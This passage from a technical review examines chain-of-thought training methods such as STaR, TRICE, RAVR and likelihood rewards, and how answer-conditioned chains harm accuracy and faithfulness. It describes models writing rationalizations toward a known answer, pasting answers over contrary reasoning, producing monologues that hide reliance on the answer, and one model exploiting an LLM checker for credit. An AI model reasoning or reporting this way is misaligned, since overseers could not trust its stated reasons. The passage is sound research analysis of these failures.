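Steps 1 and 2 would sample exactly from the posterior, p(z|x,y), if the model sampled its chains in the ordinary way, because the filter keeps each chain with probability p(y|x,z). STaR instead takes the most likely token each time. Zelikman and colleagues describe step 3 as sampling from the posterior, but it samples from the model's distribution over chains when the answer is in its prompt, which can be very different.

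Suppose, hypothetically, that a model working without the answer to the pen problem opens with "The answer is 8, because" in 1 of 1,000 attempts and writes an ordinary derivation in 500. If that opening always leads to 8 and 80% of the derivations do, filtering for correct answers keeps 400 derivations and one chain that opens with the answer. With the answer in the prompt, the model might open with it half the time, and nearly all of those chains would also pass the filter. Fine-tuning would then teach the model to open with an answer that it won't be given at test time.

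### Right answers with poor rationales

Zelikman and colleagues published a collection of bad chains from CommonsenseQA that all ended in the right answer. With five options, a guess is right 20% of the time, and simple tricks such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question raise that to about 30%, so a filter that checks only the answer keeps many bad chains.

Many of the chains only restate the question. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge, and so chose "increased knowledge". Other chains give no reason or an irrelevant one. For a question about what a small dog is likely to be barking up, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, then gave the correct answer, "tree".

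The model failed in a worse way when its training data kept some examples with the answer still marked. It seems to have learned that the marked option is always right. On a question about a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, but then chose the marked answer, "train station". The chain is readable, but it supports a different option from the one the model chose.

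STaR made chains more convincing overall. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the original model's. That model had trained without step 3, so the result isn't evidence about answer-conditioned chains. The crowdworkers also preferred its explanations to human-written ones, but many of the human ones were poor. One irrelevant sentence about rivers and valleys appeared more than 400 times in that dataset.

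As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, ratings like these measure how convincing an explanation is, not how faithful it is. Zelikman and colleagues accept this, and note that a model could easily pick an answer immediately and then write a rationale to justify it. They say that ruling this out is difficult, if not impossible.

### An experiment with 935 problems

STaR's results can't isolate the effect of answer-conditioned chains on a model, because step 3 also adds new questions to the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, removed that difference by using the same mathematics problems for both kinds of chain. They had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model, write what they call blind chains from the problem alone, and leaked chains from a prompt that also included the correct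 answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only chains with correct final answers, and only the 935 problems that had such a chain of each kind. Then they fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the blind chains and another on the leaked chains, with identical settings.

The table gives the two copies' accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The code rows come from a parallel experiment with 379 programming problems, in which the leaked prompt contained a reference solution and the filter kept only programs that passed their tests.

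| Test | Trained on blind chains | Trained on leaked chains |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (university science problems) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad qualifier) | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 68.3 | 58.8 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6 | 40.2 |
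| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 |

Qwen3-8B already scored 95.2 on MATH-500, so training on its own blind chains left that score where it was, while training on leaked chains lowered it by 16 points. The loss was zero on the easiest problems and about 20 points on the two hardest levels. The mathematics results varied little across runs (losses of 15.6, 16.6 and 16.4 points on MATH-500), but the code results varied much more.

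Length could explain the gap instead, since the leaked chains were about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each blind chain to the length of its leaked counterpart, kept the correct answer, and trained a model on the shortened chains. That model scored 95.0. The gap also remained after a similar control on the code problems.

The leaked chains were short, but the model trained on them wrote longer chains than its twin at test time. It failed to produce an answer within the limit of about 32,000 tokens on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the twin. Even on problems that both models finished, it scored 9.5 points lower.

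### Seeing the answer or arguing toward it

The leaked prompt does two things at once: it shows the answer, and it asks for a chain that gets there. Lee and colleagues separated them by keeping the answer in the prompt and changing the request. When they told the model to derive the solution from scratch and give the answer only at the end, the trained copy scored 90.7 on MATH-500 instead of 78.9. Two more neutral requests brought it to 93.7 and 94.3. So most of the harm comes from the instruction to argue toward the answer, and little from having it in view. (The cost of merely seeing it may be nearer two points than one. The two neutral versions used a slightly different training set-up, under which a model trained on blind chains scored 96.2 in a single run.)

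One measure of how the instruction changes the text is the answer-first rate, the share of chains that state the correct answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. It was 47.4% for the leaked chains, 36.0% for the derive-from-scratch chains and 26.6% for the blind chains. The measure is rough, since even a model that hasn't seen the answer mentions it early in about a quarter of its chains, perhaps because it guesses well on easy problems or a small number turns up by coincidence.

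They then split the leaked chains into 438 that state the answer early and 497 that don't, and trained a model on each set. The model trained on the early-answer chains scored 64.2 on MATH-500, and the other scored 86.2. Models trained on blind chains for the same two sets of problems scored 94.0 and 94.8, so differences between the problems explain almost none of the gap. Over three runs, the gap averaged 16.9 points after subtracting the gap between the blind-chain models.

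In their smallest and most informative test, Lee and colleagues took the 438 early chains, deleted the one line in each that first states the answer (typically 1.4% of the text), and trained again. The score rose from 64.2 to 88.8.

Lee and colleagues describe leaked chains as rationalizations that work backward from the answer and contain no real search. The deletion test does not quite fit that description. If the whole chain were an argument in reverse, removing one line should not repair most of it. The result fits better with a narrower account, in which much of the remaining reasoning is usable and the damage comes from training the model to state an answer before it has derived one. At test time the model can only guess, and the rest of the chain must then either justify the guess or depart from it. The model's outputs give this account some support. On problems it got wrong, 74% of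 its chains stated their final answer in the first fifth, compared with 45% on problems it got right.

### Other models and other recipes

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight reasoning models from four families, each trained on its own chains, and the loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. The loss correlated strongly (0.96) with how much the visible answer raised a model's answer-first rate, so a trainer could screen a model before training anything. Eight models is a small sample, though, and they excluded a ninth because both trained copies got stuck in endless loops. Leaked chains from two other model families also lowered Qwen3-8B's score, by 14.8 and 10.2 points.

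STaR itself shows the model the answer only for questions it failed. In a replica of that recipe, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 after training only on correct chains it had written without seeing the answer. It scored 91.2 when the researchers added chains written with the answer shown for the questions it had failed. In Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, adding such chains instead raised the score on CommonsenseQA by nearly four points. Both results are plausible because the models and their reasoning differed. GPT-J was a weak model that could gain a lot from training on extra questions, and its rationales were only a sentence or two long, so they contained little search that could be lost by showing the answer. Qwen3-8B could already solve nearly everything in MATH-500.

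Experiments with another training method, on-policy self-distillation, suggest the same thing. The student writes a solution, and a teacher, which is a copy of the same model with extra information in its prompt, supplies the target probabilities for each token. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), when the teacher saw only the final answer, the student's accuracy fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points and its solutions grew longer. A teacher that saw a worked solution to an unrelated problem did better. Kim, Luo and colleagues, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, attribute such losses to the way a teacher with rich information stops expressing uncertainty. The student learns to do the same, and can get worse at mathematics. Its chains are probably easier to read, because they leave out the doubts and false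 starts involved in solving a hard problem.

### Three measures of anchoring

Lee and colleagues looked for the answer itself in the chain. A model can also rely on a visible answer without stating it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this dependence anchoring and propose three measures of it. The answers they use are mostly full replies to chatbot users rather than single numbers.

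Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the chain. It excludes words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring is how much easier the chain is to predict for a model that can see the answer. With H for entropy, the measure is the average, over points t in the chain, of

H(next token | x, z up to t) − H(next token | x, y, z up to t).

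It is zero if seeing the answer y never helps, and large if the answer influences the wording throughout. To save computation, Peng and colleagues check only five points, at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the way through the chain.

Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction, from chain to answer. It is the fraction of the answer's surprise that the chain removes, which simplifies to

1 − log p(y|x,z) / log p(y|x, no chain),

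with negative values set to zero. If the answer has probability 0.01 without a chain and 0.1 after it, the score is 0.5.

Peng and colleagues treat all three as things to reduce, which is debatable for probabilistic anchoring. For a given question and a fixed model, its score rises and falls with log p(y|x,z), so it is the log-probability reward on another scale. It is also close to what Jia and colleagues call sufficiency, which they count as part of faithfulness. A sound derivation should make its conclusion more probable. Peng and colleagues say they expect some anchoring from valid reasoning and object only to a disproportionate amount, but the score alone isn't enough to tell a good argument from a leaked answer.

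### Hiding the answer, and planning first

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to give the answer away. Peng and colleagues tried a plain instruction and a stronger one that threatens punishment by an "Almighty Ruler". They also tried their own two-stage method, structural skeleton-guided reasoning.

The model first writes a skeleton of numbered steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as plan, infer, evaluate or backtrack, and a short description of the operation without its result ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). The model then writes a full chain that follows the skeleton. The answer stays in the prompt during both stages. In another version, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a large model to write chains in this format and used its chains as training data.

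The anchoring columns below use a scale on which chains written without the answer score about 0 and the middle of the four methods scores about 50. The other columns give Qwen3-8B's scores after training on 100,000 chains of each kind.

| How the chains came about | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
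| Neutral request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| "Hide the answer" | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| "Hide the answer", with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, fine-tuned writer | – | – | – | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly lowered lexical anchoring and raised trajectory anchoring by about a tenth. Peng and colleagues explain this with ironic process theory, the psychologist Daniel Wegner's account of why people told not to think of a white bear keep thinking of one. To avoid revealing the answer, the model has to keep checking its words against the answer, so the answer influences every step.

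This neat idea has little support so far. The rise was only 2% on a second model, Qwen3-8B. An earlier version of the paper used a different measure, and the effect was no longer robust after the researchers recalibrated that measure. They had good reason to replace it, because it partly tracked length. They leave for later the tests they propose for the explanation, such as whether the model attends more to the answer when told to hide it.

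The way they estimate trajectory anchoring suggests a simpler explanation. If a chain reveals its answer in the opening lines, a model without the answer in its prompt can read it there, so having it in the prompt as well adds little at any of the five checkpoints. If the chain reveals the answer later, having it in the prompt makes a difference for longer. An instruction to hide the answer could therefore raise the score just by delaying when the answer appears, without any extra monitoring.

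The skeleton method has better evidence behind it, since it lowered all three scores and produced better students on every test in the table. But every trained version scored far below Qwen3-8B's 70.0 on AIME 2025 before training. Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to training data with little competition mathematics. They didn't train a model on blind chains for the same 100,000 requests, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the visible answers.

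They ran that comparison on a smaller set of 16,000 requests, scored on ArenaHard. Blind chains gave 45.2, or 46.7 when the model picked the best of three. Neutral answer-conditioned chains gave 44.0, skeleton chains 48.2, and skeleton chains from the fine-tuned writer 55.1. Showing the answer without planning first lowered the score by about one point, far less than the 16 points on MATH-500, and planning with a skeleton more than made up for the loss. Lee and colleagues' advice always to generate blind looks right for mathematics. It is less clear for open-ended requests, although the answer-conditioned chains here probably also ended in better answers, because a stronger process had polished those answers over several rounds.

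The two studies also disagree about multiple-choice science. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on GPQA-Diamond and suggest that such questions need little derivation. Peng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's score on the test fell from 58.1 to 49.5 after training on neutral answer-conditioned chains, and recovered to 56.6 with the fine-tuned skeleton writer. Lee and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 41.9, so the two groups must have run the test quite differently. Many GPQA questions require several steps of reasoning, and Lee and colleagues may have found no penalty more because of how they ran the test than because of the question format.

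### Are these chains unfaithful?

When a model writes a chain with the answer already in its prompt, the chain is often unfaithful. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaced the correct answer in the prompt with a randomly chosen wrong one. Models set up to receive a correct answer there ended on the planted one four to five times as often as models steered by a learned prompt with no answer in it. In one case, the correct option was C and the planted one was A, and the model explained why A was right and how this ruled out B, C and D. That chain fails what Jia and colleagues call completeness, because it presents the conclusion as the result of reasoning when the planted answer determined it.

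It is much less clear that a model trained on such chains becomes unfaithful when it later works alone. Lee and colleagues measured where the answer appears in the model's chains and how often it is right, but neither measurement tests whether the chains reflect the model's actual reasons. A model that settles on an answer immediately and says so in its first line may be giving a more faithful account than one that settles immediately but writes a derivation as though it hadn't. Testing faithfulness would require editing the later steps and seeing whether the answer changes. The drop in accuracy is, if anything, mild evidence that the chains matter, because a model that ignored its chains would lose less from learning to write bad ones.

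Peng and colleagues come closer with their own swap test, in which they changed the visible answer and measured how much of the chain's content changed with it. The change was 0.90 for neutral chains and 0.86 for skeleton chains, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some change would occur on any second attempt, and they give no figure for chains rewritten with the same answer. Still, these scores don't suggest that the skeleton removed most of the chain's dependence on the answer, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning.

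Writing a chain toward a known answer hardly reduces its legibility. Peng and colleagues asked two language models to rate, out of five, how well a chain stood on its own as a derivation. Neutral answer-conditioned chains averaged 4.4 from one model and 3.6 from the other.

### Pipelines that never show the answer

Many trainers only sample chains written without seeing the answer and keep the correct ones, and reinforcement learning on correctness doesn't show the model the answer either. The 16-point penalty doesn't apply to these methods, since Lee and colleagues' blind chains passed the same filter and did no harm. But the filter on final answers accepted both the harmless blind chains and the very damaging ones written toward a known answer, so it provides little assurance about the reasoning.

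Chains written without seeing the answer can also reach it by luck. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated that about 8% of the solutions with correct final answers from Minerva, Google's mathematics model, rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning. The share was 30% at the hardest level, and about 30% on problems where only one of 256 attempts had succeeded. The posterior predicts this pattern, because lucky chains make up more of the correct attempts when sound derivations are rare. Correct attempts on problems at the edge of what the model can do are therefore the least trustworthy, even though trainers want them most.

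Zelikman and colleagues saw this when they replaced step 3 with more random sampling, which makes an occasional correct answer more likely. On addition problems, where they could check every line of working, the model's working gradually became meaningless and its progress stalled, even with no answer in the prompt.

Newer models show a version of this problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identifies six recurring types of flawed reasoning in solutions where a Qwen3-4B model trained on outcomes still reached the correct answer. In one type, called miracle steps, the model jumps to a crucial result by a route that human annotators couldn't follow. It may have remembered the result or worked it out without writing down the steps.

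How much poor reasoning passes the filter depends heavily on how easy the answer is to guess. A chain that ends in a random guess passes half the time on a yes-or-no question, and about once in a thousand times on an AIME problem, whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Zelikman and colleagues report that questions with few possible answers produce many poor rationales, and they leave open how to filter them out.

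## TRICE and its rejected alternatives: empty chains and pasted answers

STaR only roughly samples from the posterior over chains, and showing the model the answer makes the approximation worse. TRICE, the algorithm Phan and colleagues published a year later, approximates the posterior much more closely by never showing the model the answer during its main training loop. Before settling on TRICE, they tried training a second model that could see the answer. That attempt first produced empty chains, then readable ones whose reasoning was irrelevant to the answer.

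### One stored chain per question

TRICE keeps one chain in memory for each training question. Whenever a question comes up, three things happen.

1. The model writes a new chain from the question alone.
2. If the new chain ends in the right answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored chain stays.
3. Training makes the stored chain more likely. If the memory holds no correct chain for the question yet, the algorithm skips it.

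A correct new chain is an exact sample from the posterior under the fixed answer rule. A chain stored on an earlier visit is slightly out of date because the model has changed since then. Training on these samples raises the log marginal likelihood, by the gradient identity. The full version of TRICE also makes wrong new chains less likely, which reduces noise.

TRICE's memory helps most on hard questions. If the model solves a question once in 100 attempts, ordinary correctness training learns from a correct chain on about one visit in 100, while TRICE can train on the stored chain on every visit. By the end of training, TRICE had found a correct chain for about 99% of GSM8K's grade-school word problems, compared with 80% for STaR.

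A chain that reaches the right answer to a hard question by luck may also stay in the memory for a hundred visits to that question, and the model trains on it each time.

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model, by tuning a sequence of vectors placed before the question rather than the model's weights. TRICE reached 74.7% on GSM8K, compared with 19.4% for the same model tuned to answer without a chain and 58.6% for the model tuned on human-written solutions. They suggest that imitating human solutions may emphasize style over substance, because specifying how someone words an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument itself. Answer-only training avoids that problem, but it also removes a pressure that would keep the wording human.

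### Right answers for wrong reasons

In one GSM8K question, Jamie's surname is Grey, Bobbie's surname would be twice as long as Jamie's if it lost two letters, and Samantha's is three letters shorter than Bobbie's. "Grey" has four letters, so Bobbie's surname has ten and Samantha's has seven. The trained model counted five letters in "Grey" and doubled them to ten, but left out the two letters removed from Bobbie's surname, so its two mistakes cancelled out and it still reached seven.

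The model's reasoning went wrong in another way on a question from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks. In the question, loquats are the cheapest fruit on a stand, and plums cost less than apples. The model wrote that apples cost less than loquats, which contradicts the question and would put apples second. It still chose the correct option, which puts plums second.

Phan and colleagues found such cases much less common on GSM8K than on BIG-Bench Hard, where many tasks are multiple choice and easier to guess. They report that wrong reasons did not seem to stop the model from improving on most tasks, perhaps because PaLM 2 wrote better chains to begin with than the small model used for STaR. But they formally evaluated only whether the answers were right, so nobody knows how common these chains were. They also warn that many users may take the mere existence of a rationale as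 evidence that the answer is true.

Training sometimes started from bad reasoning. For a task on whether arguments are valid, the starting prompt contained three of the model's own chains that had ended in the right answer. In one of them, the model rejects an argument about football fans by repeating one of its premises. With this prompt, TRICE reached 66% on the task, compared with 41% when it started from human-written examples. Guessing would give 50%. This is weak evidence that bad examples are harmless, because it comes from one task picked out of 27, with 100 test questions. On multi-step arithmetic, where guessing hardly ever works, TRICE reached 2% with the model's own examples and 59% with human-written ones.

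### Why the chains emptied

The rejected method, reweighted wake-sleep, adds a second model called the guide, which sees both the question and the correct answer. The guide writes several chains, each chain gets a weight, and training moves both the guide and the main model towards the chains with the most weight. Writing q(z|x,y) for the guide's probability of a chain, the weight is proportional to

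p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / q(z|x,y).

Dividing by q corrects for sampling from the wrong distribution. If the guide generates a chain ten times as often as the main model would, each copy counts for a tenth as much. With unlimited samples, the weighted chains would represent the posterior exactly.

With a handful of samples, the weights favour short chains. A chain's probability is a product over its tokens, so the weight p(z|x)/q(z|x,y) is also a product, with one factor per token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each factor is 0.9 nine times in ten and 1.9 the rest of the time. The average factor is 1, and so is the average weight of a chain of any length. But a typical 20-token chain has two factors of 1.9 and eighteen of 0.9, which multiply to 0.54. A typical 100-token chain has ten factors of 1.9 and ninety of 0.9, which multiply to 0.047. Only about 7% of the 100-token chains have a weight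 above 1, but their weights are large enough to bring the average up to 1.

If the guide writes four or eight chains, it will often miss those exceptions. A typical short chain then gets more than eleven times the weight of a typical long one, even if both are correct. Training makes the guide and the model write shorter chains, and the next round gives the shortest of those more weight. In some of Phan and colleagues' runs, this continued until the chains were consistently empty.

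A short chain can lose this advantage if it is much less likely to be correct, but not on questions where every sampled chain is wrong. Phan and colleagues mention adding a small constant to handle this case, which would leave the length-biased ratio alone to determine the weights. This may be how empty chains came to be favored, though Phan and colleagues offer the length effect as only a partial explanation.

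On GSM8K the model did far worse without a chain, so the exact marginal likelihood would have favoured keeping the reasoning. The reasoning disappeared because estimating this objective from a few samples introduced error. Chains can also shrink under log-probability rewards with no guide involved, so we can't identify the cause from short chains alone.

### The pasted answer

Phan and colleagues sometimes kept the chains from becoming empty through careful initialisation and tuning of the learning rate. The guide then learned to write almost exactly what the main model would have written until the final answer, where it inserted the correct answer regardless of what the reasoning had concluded.

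The paper's example is a question about a man who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The house is now worth $200,000, so the profit is $70,000. The guide took 150% of $80,000, or $120,000, as the new value, subtracted the $130,000 in costs, and got a loss of $10,000. On the next line it gave the answer as $70,000. The main model made the same mistake in nearly the same words and answered −10,000.

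To check whether this was typical, they measured the KL divergence between the guide and the main model. In one run it averaged about 0.61 nats for everything before the answer section and about 42.5 nats within it. A divergence of 0.61 nats means that the guide was, on (geometric) average, e^0.61, or about 1.8, times as likely as the main model to write the reasoning it wrote, even though only the guide had seen the answer. For the answer section the factor is e^42.5, or about 3 × 10^18, so the main model would practically never have written those answers after that reasoning.

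Almost 99% of the divergence was in the answer section. If the guide had reasoned backwards from the answer, seeing the answer would have changed its wording throughout. Phan and colleagues conclude that the guide was just copying the answer. The chain was perfectly legible, but it was a false account of where the answer came from.

Such a chain should have a tiny weight because p(z|x) is so small. But the algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1 over the chains sampled for a question, so if every sampled chain has a pasted answer, the least implausible one still gets a large share of the weight. As with the empty chains, the exact posterior would have given these chains almost no probability.

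Phan and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative with no guide, in which the model writes four chains from the question alone and trains on the correct ones. It did worse than TRICE on BIG-Bench Hard (64.6% against 72.8%) but slightly better on GSM8K (77.9% against 74.7%). In both methods, the model writes its chains without seeing the answer, so it can't paste the answer in, except that on BIG-Bench Hard they filled TRICE's initial memory using prompts that contained the answer. Doing the same on GSM8K slowed training and gave worse results, so they dropped it.

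### Learned posteriors in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have returned to models that see the answer, because sampling from the question alone teaches little when the model almost never succeeds. Most start from a standard lower bound, in which q again stands for the distribution that sees the answer:

log p(y|x) ≥ E_q[log p(y|x,z)] − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x)).

The first term rewards chains after which the answer is likely. The second penalises q for text that the model would not write from the question alone. In principle, this penalty strongly discourages pasting the answer. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, the left side is log 0.01, or −4.6. A guide that always pastes the answer gets the maximum first term, 0, but a penalty of about 43 nats brings its total to about −43.

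The penalty is much smaller for a plausible fudge. When a chain needs an estimate and the model gives two values nearly equal probability, choosing the one that suits the answer adds less than a nat to the penalty. The penalty therefore discourages the leaks that a reader would notice most easily, but does little to prevent leaks that look like ordinary reasoning.

In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) worry that q will collapse into shortcuts such as putting answer tokens straight into the chain. They therefore train q on chains that the model writes from the question alone, weighting each by how often it leads to a correct answer. The trained q then writes eight chains per question with the answer in view. They choose among these by combining the ratio p/q with the model's accuracy when it answers after each chain.

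They also ran into the length problem and found that a chain's length correlated strongly with its ratio, so they replaced the product of the per-token factors with their geometric mean. In the invented example above, this gives 0.97 for both the 20-token and the 100-token chain, which removes the shorter chain's advantage. But the weights no longer estimate the original objective exactly.

Here, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 55.7% accuracy on five mathematics tests when the chains were written with the answer in view, and 48.2% when they were written from the question alone. Lee and colleagues found that seeing the answer hurt with prompted chains, and attribute the harm to a shift away from what the model would write unaided. This may explain the difference, since Zhou and colleagues train q to imitate unaided chains and then favour chains to which the unaided model assigns high probability. Zhou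 and colleagues' main results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the chains leaked less or were easier to follow.

*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses one model with two prompts. One prompt contains only the question. The other also contains the answer and asks for a first-person monologue that reads like a real discovery and never hints that the model has seen the answer. A monologue is rewarded only if it makes the answer more probable than the model's question-only chains do, and a KL term makes the two kinds of chain more similar.

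Lin and colleagues prove that seeing the answer improves reasoning in the sense that it raises the average of s(z), the answer's probability after chain z. When chains are sampled from the exact posterior given the answer, this average rises from μ to μ + Var(s)/μ, where μ and Var(s) are the mean and variance of s(z) over chains sampled without the answer. For two equally common chains with s(z) of 0.9 and 0.1, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.82. But a chain that simply states the answer also has a high s(z), so it counts as good reasoning by this measure. The proof also doesn't cover putting the answer in the prompt, because that does not produce the exact posterior.

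They checked for leakage in two ways. During training, they counted how often the chains mentioned a "reference answer", and the phrase became rarer. Before training, they took 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed eight times, gave it the answers, and had GPT-5 judge the resulting explanations. GPT-5 rated more than half as sound, with no sign that the model had seen the answer.

The one case they print in full gives reason to doubt both checks. The question asks which renewable source has the highest capacity factor (actual output as a share of the maximum possible). Without the answer marked, the model estimated 80–90% for hydroelectric power and 50–60% for geothermal, and chose hydroelectric. With geothermal marked as correct, the model noted the answer in its private thinking and tried to work out why it was correct. Its monologue then gave 40–60% for hydroelectric and above 60–70%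 for geothermal. GPT-5 judged that the monologue showed no signs of relying on the answer.

The new estimates may well be better, since seeing the answer could have helped the model recall something true. But the monologue is written as if the estimates led to the conclusion, when the conclusion came first. Neither a judge who reads only the monologue nor a count of a phrase that the prompt effectively forbids can detect this. The prompt calls for a chain that is legible but unfaithful about its origins. These checks don't show whether the habit carries over when the trained model has no answer to hide.

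Lin and colleagues do call the trained model's reasoning more interpretable. Their evidence is that it writes "wait" less often and "therefore" more often than a model trained by GRPO. These word counts measure style. A writer who already knows the conclusion would also hesitate less, and Lin and colleagues note that chains written with the answer visible tend to stop once they reach it.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning*, call methods like RAVR highly susceptible to answer leakage. They argue that the harm spreads from q to the model that is given only the question. They split the centre of q into a part that depends on the question and a shift caused by the answer. The question-only model has no access to the answer that determines the shift, so when it is trained to imitate q, it learns the average shift. If one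 answer shifts q by +1 and occurs 80% of the time, and the other shifts it by −1, the model learns a bias of 0.6 on every such question.

To fix this, they add a second KL term that adjusts only q, pulling it back towards what the question-only model would produce. They prove that this reduces the bias under simplifying assumptions, when the reasoning steps are vectors with a Gaussian distribution. They chose vectors because words lose visual detail, so their method produces no written chain. The argument is a good reason to suspect leakage in RAVR, but the proof does not directly cover text.

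Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, generate half their training chains from the question alone and half with the answer in view, again with a KL term. They worry that a model trained only on chains generated with the answer in view may be badly prepared to work without it. In their comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, the mixture averaged 50.2% across nine tests, against 47.8% for RAVR.

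When the model generated 90% of the chains from the question alone, the chains became shorter. The TRICE paper suggests that raising the reward was hard, so the model reduced the KL term instead by writing less. This is plausible because the KL divergence is summed over tokens, so an empty chain has zero divergence.

Throughout training, chains written with access to the answer earned more reward than those written without it, which Wen and colleagues take as evidence of useful guidance. Leakage would produce the same gap, because the reward is the log-probability of the answer, which rises when the chain leaks it. Their main results cover accuracy, length and training losses, but include no test of whether people can follow the chains or whether the chains reflect how the model reached its answers.

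They could run a first test for pasting with almost no extra work. Their method already computes each chain's probability with and without the answer in the prompt, so they could plot the difference token by token, as a finer version of the split that Phan and colleagues made in 2023. A pasted answer would appear as a spike, but a fudged estimate like the one for geothermal power might barely show. Finding it would take something like Peng and colleagues' swap test, applied to the chain's claimed facts.

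## Meta's comparison of likelihood rewards: chains that shrink to almost nothing

In 2026 Kwiatkowski and colleagues, a group mainly at Meta, rewarded chains of thought for making long reference answers more probable. The models' scores improved as the chains shrank to almost nothing. This happened with no guide model and no answer in the prompt, whereas Phan and colleagues' chains sometimes became empty during training of a guide model that could see the answer.

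### Four likelihood rewards

Correctness training needs a checker, which is hard to build for most questions outside mathematics and programming. Another language model can do the checking, but the model in training may learn to exploit it. *NOVER* (2025) describes a case in which the model wrote only the first steps of a solution, and the checker finished the calculation and gave the model credit for it.

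Likelihood rewards need no checker because they depend only on how probable the reference answer is after the chain. Four methods from 2025 use them. VeriFree (Zhou and colleagues) uses the answer's expected probability, and JEPO (Tang and colleagues) averages the probability over several chains before taking the logarithm. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues) averages the probabilities of the answer's separate tokens, and NOVER ranks the chains for a question against each other.

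In the table, s(z) is again the probability of the reference answer after chain z, and p_t is the probability of the answer's t-th token given the question, the chain and the answer's earlier tokens.

| Method | Reward for chain z |
|---|---|
| VeriFree | s(z), which is the product of all the p_t |
| RLPR | mean of the p_t, minus the same mean with no chain, kept between 0 and 1 |
| JEPO | log of the average s(z) over a group of chains, minus the same figure without z |
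| NOVER | rank by log s(z) / (answer length × N), where N = 1 + log(chain length), plus a bonus for ranking higher with fewer tokens |

Yu and colleagues average the token probabilities rather than multiply them, because a product is very sensitive to a single unlikely word. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. A product also shrinks quickly as answers get longer, and Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens.

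### Two models and four datasets

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, each with about 3 billion parameters. They used two datasets with short answers, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). They also used two with long answers, one of about 50,000 theorems with proofs from the NuminaMath collection and one of about 50,000 general instructions with responses from the Alpaca dataset.

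Meta's researchers tested the VeriFree and JEPO rewards, a simplified RLPR reward without the subtraction, and the plain log-probability, log s(z), with and without dividing by the answer's length. They compared these with correctness training on the short answers, and with supervised fine-tuning on all four datasets. The fine-tuning taught the model to give the reference answer without a chain.

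### Short answers

The table shows Llama's results on MATH. Greedy success is the share of correct answers when the model always picks the most likely next token, and sampled success is the share when it draws each token from its predicted probabilities. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the tokens of the reference answer, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | Greedy success | Sampled success | Perplexity | Chain length (tokens) |
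|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 327 |
| Correctness reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 321 |
| VeriFree reward | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 314 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 320 |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 299 |
| Supervised, no chain | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 5 |

Log-probability training and correctness training had similar greedy success, at 43.3% and 42.7%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Log-probability training did much worse on sampled success and much better on perplexity. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that every likelihood reward beat correctness training on greedy success in their main runs. That is nearly true, but with Qwen on DeepScaleR, log-probability training scored 37.9%, slightly below correctness training's 38.3%.

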